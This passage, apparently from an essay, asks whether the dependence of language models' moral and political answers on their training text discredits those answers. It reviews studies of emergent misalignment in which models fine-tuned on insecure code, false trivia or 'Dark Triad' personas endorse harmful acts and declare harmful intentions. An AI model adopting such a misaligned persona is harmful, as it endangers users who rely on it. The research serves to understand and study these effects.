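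The clearest evidence that fine-tuning changes moral judgments comes from training models on a personality. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) reports on models fine-tuned to display narcissism, psychopathy or Machiavellianism. In some of the test dilemmas, utilitarians would accept a harmful act that deontologists would reject. In the others, both would reject it. When both would reject the act, the original models endorsed it 22.3 percent of the time and the fine-tuned models 44.3 percent. Greater willingness to sacrifice one person for many cannot explain this increase, because the harm in those dilemmas does not serve the greater good.

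### Changed values or a changed character

These results may show that fine-tuning changes a model's values, meaning whatever governs its moral answers across different roles. Alternatively, fine-tuning may leave those values largely unchanged and lead the model to play a different character, as an actor might play a murderer.

Costa and Vicente describe the persona selection model, a theory that supports the second reading. According to this theory, a model learns to imitate many kinds of writer and character during pretraining, and post-training then selects one of them, the helpful assistant. Someone who secretly gives users insecure code is more likely to be malicious or sarcastic than helpful, so training on such code shifts the model towards those characters. This would explain why presenting the code as educational prevents the effect.

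Studies of models' internal activity also support this. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that a pattern they call a toxic persona controls the misaligned behaviour most strongly. Training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore normal answers. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) changed individual patterns directly, which made normal models give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time and brought misaligned models almost back to normal.

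Vetter and colleagues also found that the form of the training text mattered. Documents written by people did not reliably cause misalignment, but AI-written questions and answers with the same content did. The questions and answers may have had more effect because they show how the assistant behaves, not just what somebody once wrote. The experiment does not rule out the phrasing of AI-written text as another cause.

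The misaligned models' descriptions of themselves also fit the second reading. In Vaugrante and colleagues' study, the largest model chose harmful intentions 1 percent of the time before it was fine-tuned on the false trivia, 97 percent afterward, and 1 percent after retraining. People with bad values usually think well of themselves, so a model that readily says it prefers evil to good resembles a fictional villain more than a person with unusual moral convictions.

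Sturgeon and colleagues' results favour the first reading for emergent misalignment, though not for historical role-play. They tested internal activity, responses to challenges and later reasoning, as Slocum and colleagues had done for planted falsehoods. To test internal activity, they used a classifier that scored statements on a scale where the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1, and measured how far each kind of training moved false statements towards 1. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B. "Deeper character training" combines preference optimization towards a written description of the character with fine-tuning on the character's reflections about itself.

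| Training | Internal shift | Maintained the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of a historical character | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Deeper character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Training that causes emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Ordinary role-play training barely affected what the model represented as true, while emergent misalignment had a much larger effect (+0.28), but the two were tested on different statements. The role-play tests used mistaken beliefs of the character's time, such as the belief that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. The emergent misalignment tests used statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse those responsible for them. Such statements may be easier to shift than settled physics, and the classifier may respond to how likely a statement is to appear in text rather than to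 whether the model believes it.

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) treats character as a stable, general tendency that fine-tuning can reshape and that then persists across tasks and prompts. If a model plays the same character in every conversation and reasons from that character's beliefs, little distinguishes the model's values from the character's.

Costa and Vicente propose that fine-tuning may also damage a model's ability to represent characters. They had models answer an older version of the moral foundations questionnaire while playing 100 different people. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o chose the lowest or highest rating 19 percent of the time. This rose to 48 percent after fine-tuning on secure code and 73 percent after fine-tuning on flawed code. Answers also became less consistent when the same character was asked a question repeatedly. The flawed-code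 model's ratings differed by at least four points on a scale from 0 to 5 in 109 of 3,000 combinations of character and question, compared with two for the secure-code model and none for the original. The model's score on a broad knowledge test showed no clear decline, so these changes did not simply reflect a loss of general ability.

Some moral answers may therefore change because the model has no settled answer, not because it has new values or a new character. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by giving a fine-tuned model the same dilemmas with no assigned character, while it plays several unrelated characters, and when it is told to answer as an ordinary helpful assistant. New values should affect the answers in all three conditions, but a new default character should affect them only when the prompt doesn't specify another one. The same test would help interpret the results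 from Tice and colleagues' models, whose pretraining data included stories about AI and which were asked what an AI would do.

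## Size and stability of the measured shifts

In all the main experiments, models trained on different text gave different answers, but the experiments changed very different texts and measured the answers in different ways. The table gives one prominent result from each. Several are the largest effects the researchers reported, so they are not typical.

| Study | Changed text | Outcome measure | Shift | Control | Training repeated? |
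|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Left-leaning Reddit posts, 33–47 million tokens | Social score, −10 to 10 | 2.97 to −3.03 | Right-leaning and center posts | On a second model |
| Elbouanani and colleagues | Grokipedia articles, 165 or 172 million tokens | Left-wing users' lead in having their arguments adopted | −14.4 and −8.5 points | Wikipedia articles on the same subjects | On a second model size, with the same random seed |
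| Waight and colleagues | State-scripted Chinese news, 3.3 million tokens | Win rate against the original model | Almost 80% (50% means no change) | Unscripted news and random web pages | On a second model |
| Tice and colleagues | Stories of well-behaved AI, about 1% of 550 billion tokens | Misaligned choices by the base model | 44.7% to 9.2% | Ordinary corpus | Not exactly, but five related models agreed |
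| Minder and colleagues | Moral reflections from the start of training, 0.55% of 500 billion tokens | Risky choices | About −19 points | The same tokens, with the reflections only at the end | At a smaller scale (about −4 points) |
| Yakura and colleagues | Only text from before 1931, 260 billion tokens | Verdicts on 12 moral subjects | Opposite to GPT-5.5's on 10 | No matched model | No |
| Bhatia and colleagues | WildChat, 256,000 examples | Probability of a neutral response on immigration | +0.38 | Alpaca (+0.01) | On other base models |
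| Bhatia and colleagues | 9,453 response pairs that prefer support | Probability of supporting abortion | +0.84 | The same pairs with the preference reversed | With two other algorithms, which had less effect |
| *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* | 200 right-leaning economics answers | Left-leaning choices on 159 questions | 60% to 23% | Balanced economics answers | On a second model, with a smaller shift |
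| Vaugrante and colleagues | 800 wrong trivia answers | Harmfulness, 1 to 5 | 1.29 to 4.20 | Retraining on correct answers (1.72) | On two smaller models |

Repeating an experiment on another model tests whether the effect is general, but does not measure how much the result would vary if researchers trained the same model on the same text again.

### Why the shifts cannot be ranked

The same change in a model can look large on one measure and small on another, so the table's figures of 14.4 for Grokipedia and 6 for left-leaning Reddit don't show that Grokipedia had more than twice the effect.

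Suppose one training set raises the probability of a right-leaning answer from 45 to 55 percent on every question in a test, and another raises it from 10 to 40 percent. A questionnaire score might use only the model's more probable answer to each question and range from −10 (all left) to 10 (all right). A win rate would compare one answer from the trained model with one from the original, counting a tie as half a win.

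| Probability of a right-leaning answer | Change in probability | Questionnaire score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% to 55% | 10 points | −10 to 10 | 55% |
| 10% to 40% | 30 points | Stays at −10 | 65% |

The change from 10 to 40 percent is three times as large in probability as the other change and has the higher win rate. However, it does not affect the questionnaire score, while the smaller change moves the score from one end of the scale to the other.

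Comparisons within a study are safer because the measure stays the same. To compare studies, researchers would have to give all the trained models the same test. Even then, they could not tell from the amounts of text which kind has the strongest effect, because 200 example responses may shift a model's outputs far more than 200 news articles.

### Changing the wording

A shift in a model's answers means little if a trivial rewording of the question would have moved them just as far. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) examined this problem by giving the 62 statements of the political compass test to Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, with the request for an opinion worded in ten ways.

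Asking Mistral how it "perceives" each statement, instead of asking for its "perspective", moved its economic score from −3.6 to −6.0 and its social score from −5.2 to −3.5. Across the ten wordings, Mistral gave contradictory answers to 14 of the 62 statements and GPT-3.5 to 23. But both models stayed on the left and liberal sides of the two axes with every wording.

The 2.4-point change in Mistral's economic score is larger than the average economic shifts that Feng and colleagues obtained from partisan text, which were below 1 point. Their results can still hold, because a wording that pushes a model's score 2 points to the left both before and after training doesn't affect the difference between the two scores. The measured shift is less reliable if training has a different effect under different wordings. Feng and colleagues tried six versions of their prompt and of the statements, and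 GPT-2, one of the two models they trained further, was the least stable of those they tested. Their small shifts in GPT-2 are therefore less certain than the large one in RoBERTa.

Some researchers still defend the test. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites work by David Rozado in which models leaned in the same direction on several questionnaires, although it limits its own conclusions to how models answer forced-choice questions. Feng and colleagues report similar findings with a second questionnaire. Agreement between questionnaires is evidence for the direction of a lean, but it can't rule out an effect of their shared format.

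### Irrelevant details and short cues

Text unrelated to the question can also change a model's answer. D'Avenia and Basile (2025), in *Quantifying the Influence of Irrelevant Contexts on Political Opinions Produced by LLMs*, placed the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article before each compass statement. In their main model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B modified to refuse less often, a paragraph about tables moved the economic score 1.19 points to the right, and paragraphs about bottles, cups and plates had similar effects. Paragraphs about these objects generally had little effect on the Mistral models. A paragraph about Donald Trump moved the main model's score by 5.25 points.

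Moral answers also depend on how the options are labeled. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) changed the option labels in dilemmas about self-driving cars from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". This altered 53 percent of Llama 2 7B's answers, about what picking at random between two options would produce, and 20 percent of the much larger Llama 3.1 70B's.

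Oh and Demberg also found that an earlier study had distributed the options unevenly between the two labels. The outcome that spared pets rather than people, for instance, appeared about three times as often under "Case 1" as under "Case 2". A model that tended to choose "Case 1" would have seemed to value pets more than people. The models were accurate under all the prompt variations when the choice did not involve a dilemma, so the instability was greatest where moral considerations conflict.

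However, models' answers can shift even when a moral question has an obvious answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short emotional stories, such as an encounter with a foul smell, before questions of this kind. The unpleasant stories lowered the probability of the moral choice by more than 30 percentage points on average in Llama 3.2 3B. This was the most extreme result, and the model is very small and also became less likely to make the moral choice after neutral and pleasant stories. Compared with neutral stories, unpleasant ones lowered the probability by little more than 10 points even in the most affected model. For the larger GPT-4.1, many of the effects on judgments of other people were not statistically significant.

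To judge whether such changes exceed ordinary randomness, researchers need to know how much the answers vary when the same test is repeated. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) gave five families of models three sets of forced choices, including which of two groups of people to save, and added short cues favouring one option or the other. The cues moved the rate at which models chose an option by 12 to 18 percentage points on average, while repeating the original test without a cue moved it by only 1.1 to 2.5 points.

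In an extreme case, a question about age, DeepSeek chose one group 47 percent of the time when the prompt contained no cue. When the prompt included a sentence stating which group a thoughtful AI assistant would favour, the rate was 2 or 95 percent, depending on the group named. Some of the cues are relevant to the answer, since a user who states a preference tells the model something about what they want. But the shifts show that a moral score measured with a prompt without cues may not hold in a conversation.

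Some of the training results are large or varied enough to withstand these objections. Tice and colleagues averaged over eight layouts of each question, and the stories of good behaviour worked on two separate sets of questions. The reversal on abortion in Bhatia and colleagues' preference experiment is far larger than the typical effect of a cue. In Elbouanani and colleagues' encyclopedia experiment, the simulated users varied in expertise and style of argument, so the result does not depend on one way of putting a case, though it comes only from the 62 compass statements. The original preference for left-wing users also appeared on 50 contemporary policy questions, where Qwen3-32B adopted 35.0 percent of left-wing users' arguments and 19.2 percent of right-wing users'. The researchers did not report the effect of Grokipedia on those questions.

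### Forced choices and open answers

The political compass test has no neutral option, and many models do not choose a side unless the prompt requires it. When Röttger and colleagues offered the four standard answers without requiring a choice, Zephyr and three of the four GPT versions never gave a usable answer. The model with the most usable answers gave them for about three-quarters of the statements. In a sample of 100 unusable responses, 63 gave arguments for both sides and six were refusals.

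The researchers then removed the answer options and asked Mistral and GPT-3.5 for free text, such as a blog post that took a clear stance. On about a third of the statements, a model that had mostly agreed in the multiple-choice version now mostly disagreed. No statement changed in the other direction. Much of the difference may therefore come from a general tendency to agree with any statement presented as multiple choice. This tendency can look like a political view, because agreeing with "the rich are too highly taxed" counts as right-wing. Training that only makes a model more agreeable could also move its compass score.

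In *The Neutral Mask*, Wendy Tam argues that the left lean in many earlier studies may be an artifact of forced-choice questions. Tam gave 84 unfinished sentences on political, historical, scientific and everyday subjects to the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model often took a side, though not always the same one. It called Medicare for All a disaster and abortion access a right. The post-trained version described Medicare for All neutrally and offered arguments on both sides of the abortion question. Tam found no partisan stance in any of its 84 responses. A model like this might pick left-wing options on a questionnaire only because it has to pick something.

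Models take sides in open debate. Elbouanani and colleagues let models disagree with a user or accept an argument with reservations. In their first replies, before any sustained pressure, the models adopted 40.3 percent of arguments for progressive positions and 7.3 percent of those for conservative ones. By the fifth turn, these shares had risen to 68.4 and 26.7 percent. In conversations based on real debates, with both participants present, the models preferred left-wing participants in 61 percent of comparisons and right-wing ones in 33 percent. Human voters had divided their verdicts more evenly.

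The judges in this study had no neutral label for a model's own stance on a statement, so they could have classified a balanced reply as partisan. The adoption figures are less vulnerable to this problem because a reply that gave both sides equal weight should count as challenging or qualifying the user's argument, whichever side the user was on. A model that was always balanced would therefore show no gap. Tam's result and this one come from different models and tasks, and both can be right because a model may stay neutral when it completes a sentence and still be more easily persuaded by arguments from the left.

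The artifact argument is also weaker against training experiments than against studies of a single model. If two copies of a model take the same forced-choice test, the format cannot by itself explain why they answer differently. The format can still hide what they would say if they were free to decline. The results for Chinese state news, Grokipedia and WildChat avoid this problem because the models wrote open answers. The slanted economics answers shifted both GPT-4.1's open responses and its forced choices. RoBERTa's 6-point shift was measured only on a test that reduced its answers to agreement or disagreement.

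### Stability after later training

Tam also looked for partisanship in the models' internal activity. A classifier trained on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress could usually distinguish Republican from Democratic text by the activity the text produced in the post-trained Llama. When Tam used the classifier to score the activity produced by the 84 sentences, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.235 in the base model and 0.07 in the post-trained one. Tam concludes that post-training compressed the partisan structure but did not remove it.

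One extreme score, for a sentence about the conservative Heritage Foundation, widens the base model's spread, but the standard deviation would still be about 0.20 without it, so the difference between the base and post-trained models does not depend on that sentence. A more serious problem is that Tam fitted the classifier to the post-trained model, so its scores for the base model may not measure partisanship at all, as Tam acknowledges. The evidence that partisan information survives post-training is therefore stronger than the evidence that post-training compressed it, and both come from one 8-billion-parameter model. If other models are similar, balanced answers from a post-trained model are weak evidence that its pretraining text had no political effect.

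The shifts varied in how well they survived further training. The effects of Waight and colleagues' scripted news and of Tice and colleagues' stories of good behaviour both persisted after post-training. Stories of bad behaviour had a lasting bad effect only when they came late in pretraining. Retraining on correct trivia only partly undid the harm from false trivia.

Elbouanani and colleagues tested their models directly after the encyclopedia training, so it is unknown whether the Grokipedia shift would survive the post-training that a commercial model receives.

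### Questions, wordings and training runs

More questions can average out some of this instability. Suppose that answers to a question vary with its wording by a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and that a test asks 62 questions in one wording each. If the wording effects are independent, the average has a standard error of

15 / √62 = 1.9 points

The standard error of the difference between two models tested with separately chosen wordings is 1.9 × √2, or 2.7 points. A 14-point shift is about five times that, so it would be easy to distinguish from noise.

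The calculation fails if the same wording affects every question in the same direction. Someone who asks for a model's "perspective" 62 times has tested only one wording. D'Avenia and Basile estimated that the ten question templates contributed a variance of 0.647 to economic scores, and the four ways of pressing for an answer contributed 0.363. Together they give a standard deviation of about 1 point on the 20-point scale, even though every score already averaged over all the statements. Adding statements would not reduce it, so researchers have to use several templates, or at least the same ones for every model they compare.

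Variation between training runs is another source of error that more questions cannot reduce. If e is the standard error from the questions and r is the standard deviation between training runs, the difference between two models that researchers trained once each has a standard error of

√(e² + 2r²)

With more questions e shrinks towards zero, but r stays the same. Most of these studies never measured r.

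The confidence intervals in Elbouanani and colleagues' encyclopedia experiment imply that e is about 1.3 points for the smaller model and 1.2 for the larger. The 14.4-point shift would therefore lose significance at the 5 percent level if r were above about 5 points, and the 8.5-point shift if r were above about 3. r could conceivably be that large, but both models shifted in the same direction, which would be less likely if chance in training were responsible.

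Tice and colleagues found that training on stories of bad behaviour raised the rate of misaligned choices by 6 points. By the same calculation, that rise would be insignificant if r were only 2 points. The 35-point fall after training on stories of good behaviour would be insignificant only if r were at least about 13 points, and the scores of the six models trained on such stories were much too close together for r to be that large.

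Other findings, including the effects of scripted news and flawed code, appeared in more than one model, so they are unlikely to be accidents of a single run. The comparison between talkie and GPT-5.5 lacks this support because it involves only one model of each kind. Any one of the smaller shifts Feng and colleagues measured could be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the general tendency of left-leaning and right-leaning corpora to push models in opposite directions.

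Training each version k times and averaging the results would reduce the 2r² term in the formula to 2r²/k. Repeating pretraining takes a lot of compute, but repeating fine-tuning on 200 economics answers or 800 trivia questions would take far less. Even three runs per dataset would give a rough estimate of r.

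## What the shifts do and do not prove in a debunking argument

Several of the shifts in models' answers are too large or too widely repeated to be due to chance. So the debunking argument's first premise, that a model would have answered differently after training on other text, is true of some models and some questions. How much doubt this casts on their answers depends on when an irrelevant influence undermines a view, a question philosophers have debated mainly about people.

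### When an irrelevant influence is a reason for doubt

According to Vavova, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that the cause of a belief is never a reason to doubt it. On this view, Cohen's reasons for accepting the analytic/synthetic distinction are good or bad regardless of where he went to university, and if they are good, he can count himself lucky to have gone to Oxford. Vavova objects that the same reasoning would let people ignore plain evidence of error. Someone who learns that a hypnotist made them believe Portland is the capital of Maine should doubt that belief, even though the hypnosis has no bearing on which city is the capital.

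Vavova illustrates the problem with an imaginary experiment. Volunteers watch a video, read some data on pet therapy for the elderly and become convinced that it works. The experimenters then reveal that half the videos contained subliminal cues that pushed viewers towards one reading of the data, and refuse to say who saw them. Each volunteer has a 50 percent chance of having misread the data, and so should become less confident that the therapy works. The experimenters might have been influenced in the same way, but they have no particular reason to think so.

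The resulting principle is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the disputed belief or on the arguments for it. Vavova rejects the more demanding principle that people must revise a belief unless they have independent reason to think they are right. Nobody could meet that standard for all their beliefs at once, because there would be nothing left to judge them by.

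Cohen fails even the milder test. He thought Oxford and Harvard were equally good places to learn philosophy, yet their graduates reached opposite conclusions, so if the question has a correct answer, one group is wrong. No independent evidence suggests that the Harvard group is the one that is wrong. Cohen could justifiably have kept his belief if, say, Quine had been a captivating teacher and Oxford's A. J. Ayer a dull one, because Harvard students would then have been more likely to follow Quine uncritically.

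Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, proposes a narrower condition, that an irrelevant influence should lower people's confidence only if it put them at risk of violating their own standards of reasoning. For example, a pilot who has calculated that there is enough fuel to reach Hawaii should doubt the result if she notices that the plane is high enough to cause oxygen deprivation, which impairs judgment without any feeling of illness. Cohen is in a similar position if both universities teach the same standards but students are less critical of local experts' arguments. If the universities instead teach different standards and their students apply them perfectly, Elga thinks Cohen has no special reason for doubt, only a reminder of the general sceptical worry that a coherent set of beliefs might still be wrong. Vavova's principle seems to require more doubt in this case, because Cohen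 still has no independent reason to prefer Oxford's standards.

White argues that irrelevant influences are worrying only because they reveal disagreement. Mogensen (2016), in *Contingency Anxiety and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, defends a similar view. Vavova replies that if a dictator brainwashed everyone into the same belief, the belief would be suspect even though nobody disagreed.

The dispute affects what the training experiments can add to a debunking argument. If the whole problem is disagreement, a model that can reproduce either side adds little, since we already knew that left-wing and right-wing people disagree about taxes. The experiments may add more if the problem is unreliability, by showing something new about how a model arrives at its answers.

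### A numerical example

Suppose a model asserts a disputed claim p with probability 0.9 after training on corpus A and 0.2 after training on corpus B. A reader sees the assertion but doesn't know which corpus the developer used. Suppose also that the developer is more likely to have ended up with A if p is true (0.6) than if it is false (0.4), perhaps because people write more in support of claims that are true. The probability of the assertion is then

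if p is true: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

if p is false: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48

The ratio of the two, about 1.3, measures how strongly the assertion supports p. A reader who gave p a probability of 50 percent should now raise it to 56 percent. The table repeats the calculation for other relationships between the corpus and the truth.

| Probability of corpus A if p is true | Probability of corpus A if p is false | Support for p (ratio) | Reader moves from 50% to |
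|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.3 | 81% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 44% |

The model is equally sensitive to its corpus in every row, at 0.9 against 0.2, and a training experiment measures these two figures. Retraining cannot reveal the figures in the first two columns, which determine whether the model's assertion has any value as evidence, because they depend on how people came to write and collect the text.

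The model's assertion can be evidence about p only if it depends on the corpus. If the model asserted p with probability 0.9 after training on either corpus, the ratio would be 1 in every row, and the assertion would give no information about whether p is true. This calculation assumes that the truth of p can affect the answer only through the corpus. That assumption fails when a model can work out the answer from premises common to both corpora, as in arithmetic. The first premise of the debunking argument is therefore compatible with the assertion being strong evidence for the claim, no evidence, or evidence against it.

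### How the text changes the answer

The philosopher Joshua May has argued that debunkers of ordinary moral beliefs must find an influence on those beliefs that is both substantial and defective, and that they rarely do. Demaree-Cotton, in *Analyzing debunking arguments in moral psychology*, agrees that debunkers need both, but objects that May treats dependence on an irrelevant factor as if it were already a defect.

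In Demaree-Cotton's example, an experimenter makes a volunteer angry before presenting a story about possible wrongdoing. The anger makes the volunteer feel important, so the volunteer considers carefully whether anyone in the story suffers an injustice and concludes that someone does. In a cheerful mood, the same volunteer would have daydreamed and guessed that nothing was wrong. The judgment depends on the anger, but the volunteer still reached it through careful thought, and the fact that they would have been careless in another mood does not discredit it. An irrelevant factor can also change which evidence a person notices. Even a large effect is therefore not enough for a debunking argument, which needs a reason to think that the process behind the actual judgment was bad.

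By this standard, the 35-point fall in misaligned choices after training on stories about well-behaved AI is no more damaging than a 5-point fall. Next-token training isn't defective in itself just because it takes no account of whether the text is true. A process that follows its sources is about as reliable as they are. For example, a pupil who believes everything in a good textbook will end up with mostly true beliefs.

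A few experiments do suggest that models' political outputs come from a bad process. Training on right-leaning economics answers made GPT-4.1 more likely to choose a right turn at a fork in the road. Training on crime changed models' answers on other political topics, and training on wrong trivia answers led a model to recommend closing borders. A false trivia answer contains no reason for or against a migration policy, as a news article about migration can.

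Prompting experiments also provide evidence about process. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests on personal disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Superficial edits had little effect on whom the models blamed. Changing the narrator's point of view, or whether the model gave its verdict before or after its explanation, had more effect, although neither change added moral evidence. Demaree-Cotton's point applies to the effect of order, because a model that explains first may weigh the case more carefully. If so, that effect discredits only the verdicts given before an explanation.

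When Shaw and colleagues placed unpleasant stories before moral questions, some models became less likely to choose the obviously right action. This effect is harder to excuse. Questions with agreed answers show whether an influence produces mistakes as well as changes. People have similar weaknesses, and Shaw and colleagues cite research in which the smell of cinnamon rolls or the level of background noise affected human moral judgments.

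### Factual answers also depend on the corpus

Slocum and colleagues trained a model to give the wrong baking temperature for cakes. If dependence on the corpus were enough to discredit an answer, it would also discredit the correct temperature given by an ordinarily trained model, so the argument would prove too much. Vavova makes the same point about people. Irrelevant factors influence all our beliefs, so if such influence were always damaging, we could keep hardly any of them.

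A defender of the debunking argument can answer that readers have other ways to check a baking temperature. They can bake a cake, and they also know that the researchers invented the documents with the wrong figure, so they have an independent reason to trust one corpus over the other. Views on redistribution can't be tested this way, and a reader who considers two corpora equally trustworthy is in Cohen's position.

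This limits the argument to answers for which readers cannot rank the corpora independently. Some political claims can still be checked, since readers can use statistics to find out whether crime is at a record level and research to assess whether hitting children prevents worse behaviour. Only what remains after such checks is comparable to the analytic/synthetic distinction.

An independent ranking is also hard to obtain. Grokipedia cites blacklisted sources more often than Wikipedia does, but Wikipedia's own editors drew up the blacklist. Someone who suspects those editors of political bias will want a different test, such as the accuracy of both encyclopedias on dates, quotations and election results. If one encyclopedia proved more accurate, that would be only modest evidence that its judgments about fairness were also better.

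### Corpora that nobody would have used

An experimenter can build a corpus to produce almost any answer, so one objection is that the result shows only a remote possibility of error. Vavova's distinction between possible and probable error supports this objection. If a friend remarks that we might all be brains in vats, you have no new reason to worry. If the friend confesses to having tossed a coin yesterday to decide whether to put your brain in one, you do. An experiment that shows what a model would say after training on text no developer would choose is closer to the first case, where error is merely possible.

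The political differences between realistic alternative training datasets may be small, as they are between the Pile and RefinedWeb. Alpaca and WildChat did produce models with different stances on immigration, but the WildChat model was neutral, which doesn't contradict a model that supports immigration.

The largest shifts came from less realistic text. Bhatia and colleagues moved the same model strongly for or against abortion by reversing which response in each pair was "preferred". This result gives the clearest support for the second premise, because both datasets contained exactly the same arguments, so neither could have offered better evidence. It is less useful for estimating the chance of error, since ordinary preference datasets do not reward the same side of a political question every time.

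Remote alternatives can still be useful. Vavova argues that the worry is about the reliability of the actual process, not about an alternative self who believes something else. If evolution had gone differently, there might have been only slugs and nobody to disagree with us, yet evolution could still have distorted our thinking. Similarly, an artificial corpus can reveal how a model responds to text, just as an engineer can test a medical thermometer in boiling water even though no patient gets that hot.

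The other use concerns corpora that are missing only by accident. White considers a version of Cohen's story in which Harvard has no graduate students but would have produced opponents of the distinction if it had. White accepts that their absence should not reassure Cohen. A corpus that a developer passed over because of cost or copyright is like those missing students. So is text from 1930, because the people who wrote it existed and disagreed with us, even though no company would sell an assistant trained only on that text.

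### Training on truth and the political lean that followed

The second premise fails if one corpus contains better evidence than the other, but an experiment on truthfulness shows that evidence can be hard to separate from slant. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models, which score text and can guide the later training of an assistant, to score true statements above false ones. They started from base Pythia models of three sizes and trained them separately on four datasets: claims about entities from Wikipedia, science questions, questions designed to elicit falsehoods, and about 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods generated by other models. Political content made up about 2 percent of one dataset and less than 1 percent of the others, and the researchers removed what they found.

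They then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair had one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic, similar in style and length. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset. The researchers repeated each combination five times on different portions of the data, so this result is unlikely to come from one unusual run. The lean was usually stronger in larger models. It was strong on labor unions, but right-leaning statements scored higher on taxation and the death penalty.

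These results do not show that left-leaning views are correct, since a question about chemistry contains no evidence about whether workers should join unions. Fulay and colleagues also tested whether true and left-leaning statements share superficial features, such as fewer negations, by training a very simple model that uses only sequences of three words. It showed a similar lean on the generated facts but not on the other datasets, and the researchers leave the cause open.

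Pythia may have already learned to associate factual prose with left-leaning text when it was pretrained on the Pile, whose political documents lean left. Training on statements labeled "true" or "false" could then have strengthened the association. Researchers could test this by training reward models on the same statements with the labels assigned at random. If those models also leaned left, the truth of the statements would explain little of the shift. Researchers could also repeat the original training on a base model pretrained on mostly right-leaning text.

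The result shows that a model can move left after training that contains almost no politics, so a political shift does not prove that somebody added a slant. A respectable cause does not make the new answer better supported either. Truth is about as relevant as an influence can be, but if it changed the reward models' preferences through an association between scientific prose and support for unions, their preference for unions would deserve no extra trust. Demaree-Cotton's demand for a mechanism therefore applies to influences that look good as well as bad.

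### Text written without regard to truth

State-scripted news is the strongest case for the second premise. An official who orders newspapers to call local elections fair would presumably give the same order if the elections were rigged. The text is then equally likely to exist whether the claim is true or false, so it fits the row of the table where the assertion provides no support. If a government issues denials mainly when the accusations are true, a denial is evidence for the accusation, as in the last row.

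Readers also have the independent reason that Vavova's principle requires. They don't need to decide whether a government's elections are fair before learning that it writes its newspapers' articles. Cohen had no comparable information about Oxford. The readers' case is closer to Vavova's examples of brainwashing, in which the victim should lose confidence in a belief on learning what happened, even if the belief is true.

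But a commercial model also learns from other text, so official text may weaken an answer without making it worthless. Suppose that a model without any state text would call elections fair with probability 0.8 if they were fair and 0.3 if they were not. The assertion supports fairness by a ratio of 2.7. Now suppose that state text determines the answer a quarter of the time, always in the government's favour:

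if the elections are fair: 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 = 0.85

if they are not: 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.475

The ratio for a favorable answer falls to 1.8. But in both versions, the model is 3.5 times as likely to call the elections unfair when they are unfair as when they are fair. On these invented figures, readers should give less weight to the model's praise of the government and as much weight as before to its criticism.

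Indifference to truth also varies by subject. A government that scripts news about its leaders still has good reason to publish the correct vaccination schedule. The argument therefore applies fully only to subjects on which a government cares what people believe but not whether those beliefs are true.

### Why agreement between models may add little

When ten models from different companies all assert p, the support for p multiplies if their corpora came about independently. In the original example, each assertion supports p by a ratio of 1.29, so ten independent assertions would support it by a ratio of 1.29¹⁰, or about 13.

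Now suppose that all ten models learned from the same corpus. Their agreement is then evidence about p only because it indicates which corpus that was. Corpus A is 1.5 times as likely if p is true (0.6 against 0.4), so the combined support can never exceed 1.5, however many models agree. Ten models already come very close to that limit, so a hundred would add almost nothing.

Real models fall between these extremes, but probably nearer the second on politics, given how alike the Pile and RefinedWeb are. Post-training can add more common sources. OpenAI models wrote the responses in both WildChat and Alpaca, so developers who train on those datasets may pass the same habits to their own models. Agreement between two models would be stronger evidence if their sources differed in ways that matter to the question, for example if one trained mainly on Chinese text and the other on American text.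 Even then, the evidence would be weaker if either model had trained on the other's responses.

### The reader who relies on a model

All this applies even if models believe nothing, because the debunking argument can target the beliefs of a person who accepts their answers. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines a separate set of debunking arguments, which aim to discredit the common impression that language models have mental lives. Someone could reject those arguments, conclude that a model sincerely believes taxes should be higher, and still have no reason to share that belief.

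A reader is worse placed than Cohen in one respect. Elga imagines Jill, whose parents tossed a coin when she was an infant to decide whether to give her a treatment that makes arguments for God's existence seem more persuasive. Jill can accept that the coin affected her whole way of judging such arguments. If she then finds no conflict with her own standards, Elga thinks she may reasonably consider herself lucky, because she has no other way of judging them.

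Elga does not extend this permission to the senses. People who put on tinted glasses correct for the tint, and someone who learns that a coin toss decided whether their experiences are real cannot simply assume that the toss made them real. A model's answer is like a sensory appearance because the reader can step back from it, ask how the model came to give it and discount it accordingly. "How lucky that I picked the model with the right corpus" is therefore a poor defence, even if Jill's version of it is a good one.

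The reader's own biases can spoil the correction. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, notes that most of our beliefs come from what other people tell us, and considers how we dismiss what they say as biased. If a conservative mentions training data only when a model favours higher taxes, or a progressive only when a model opposes them, neither is using a reason independent of their own view on taxes.

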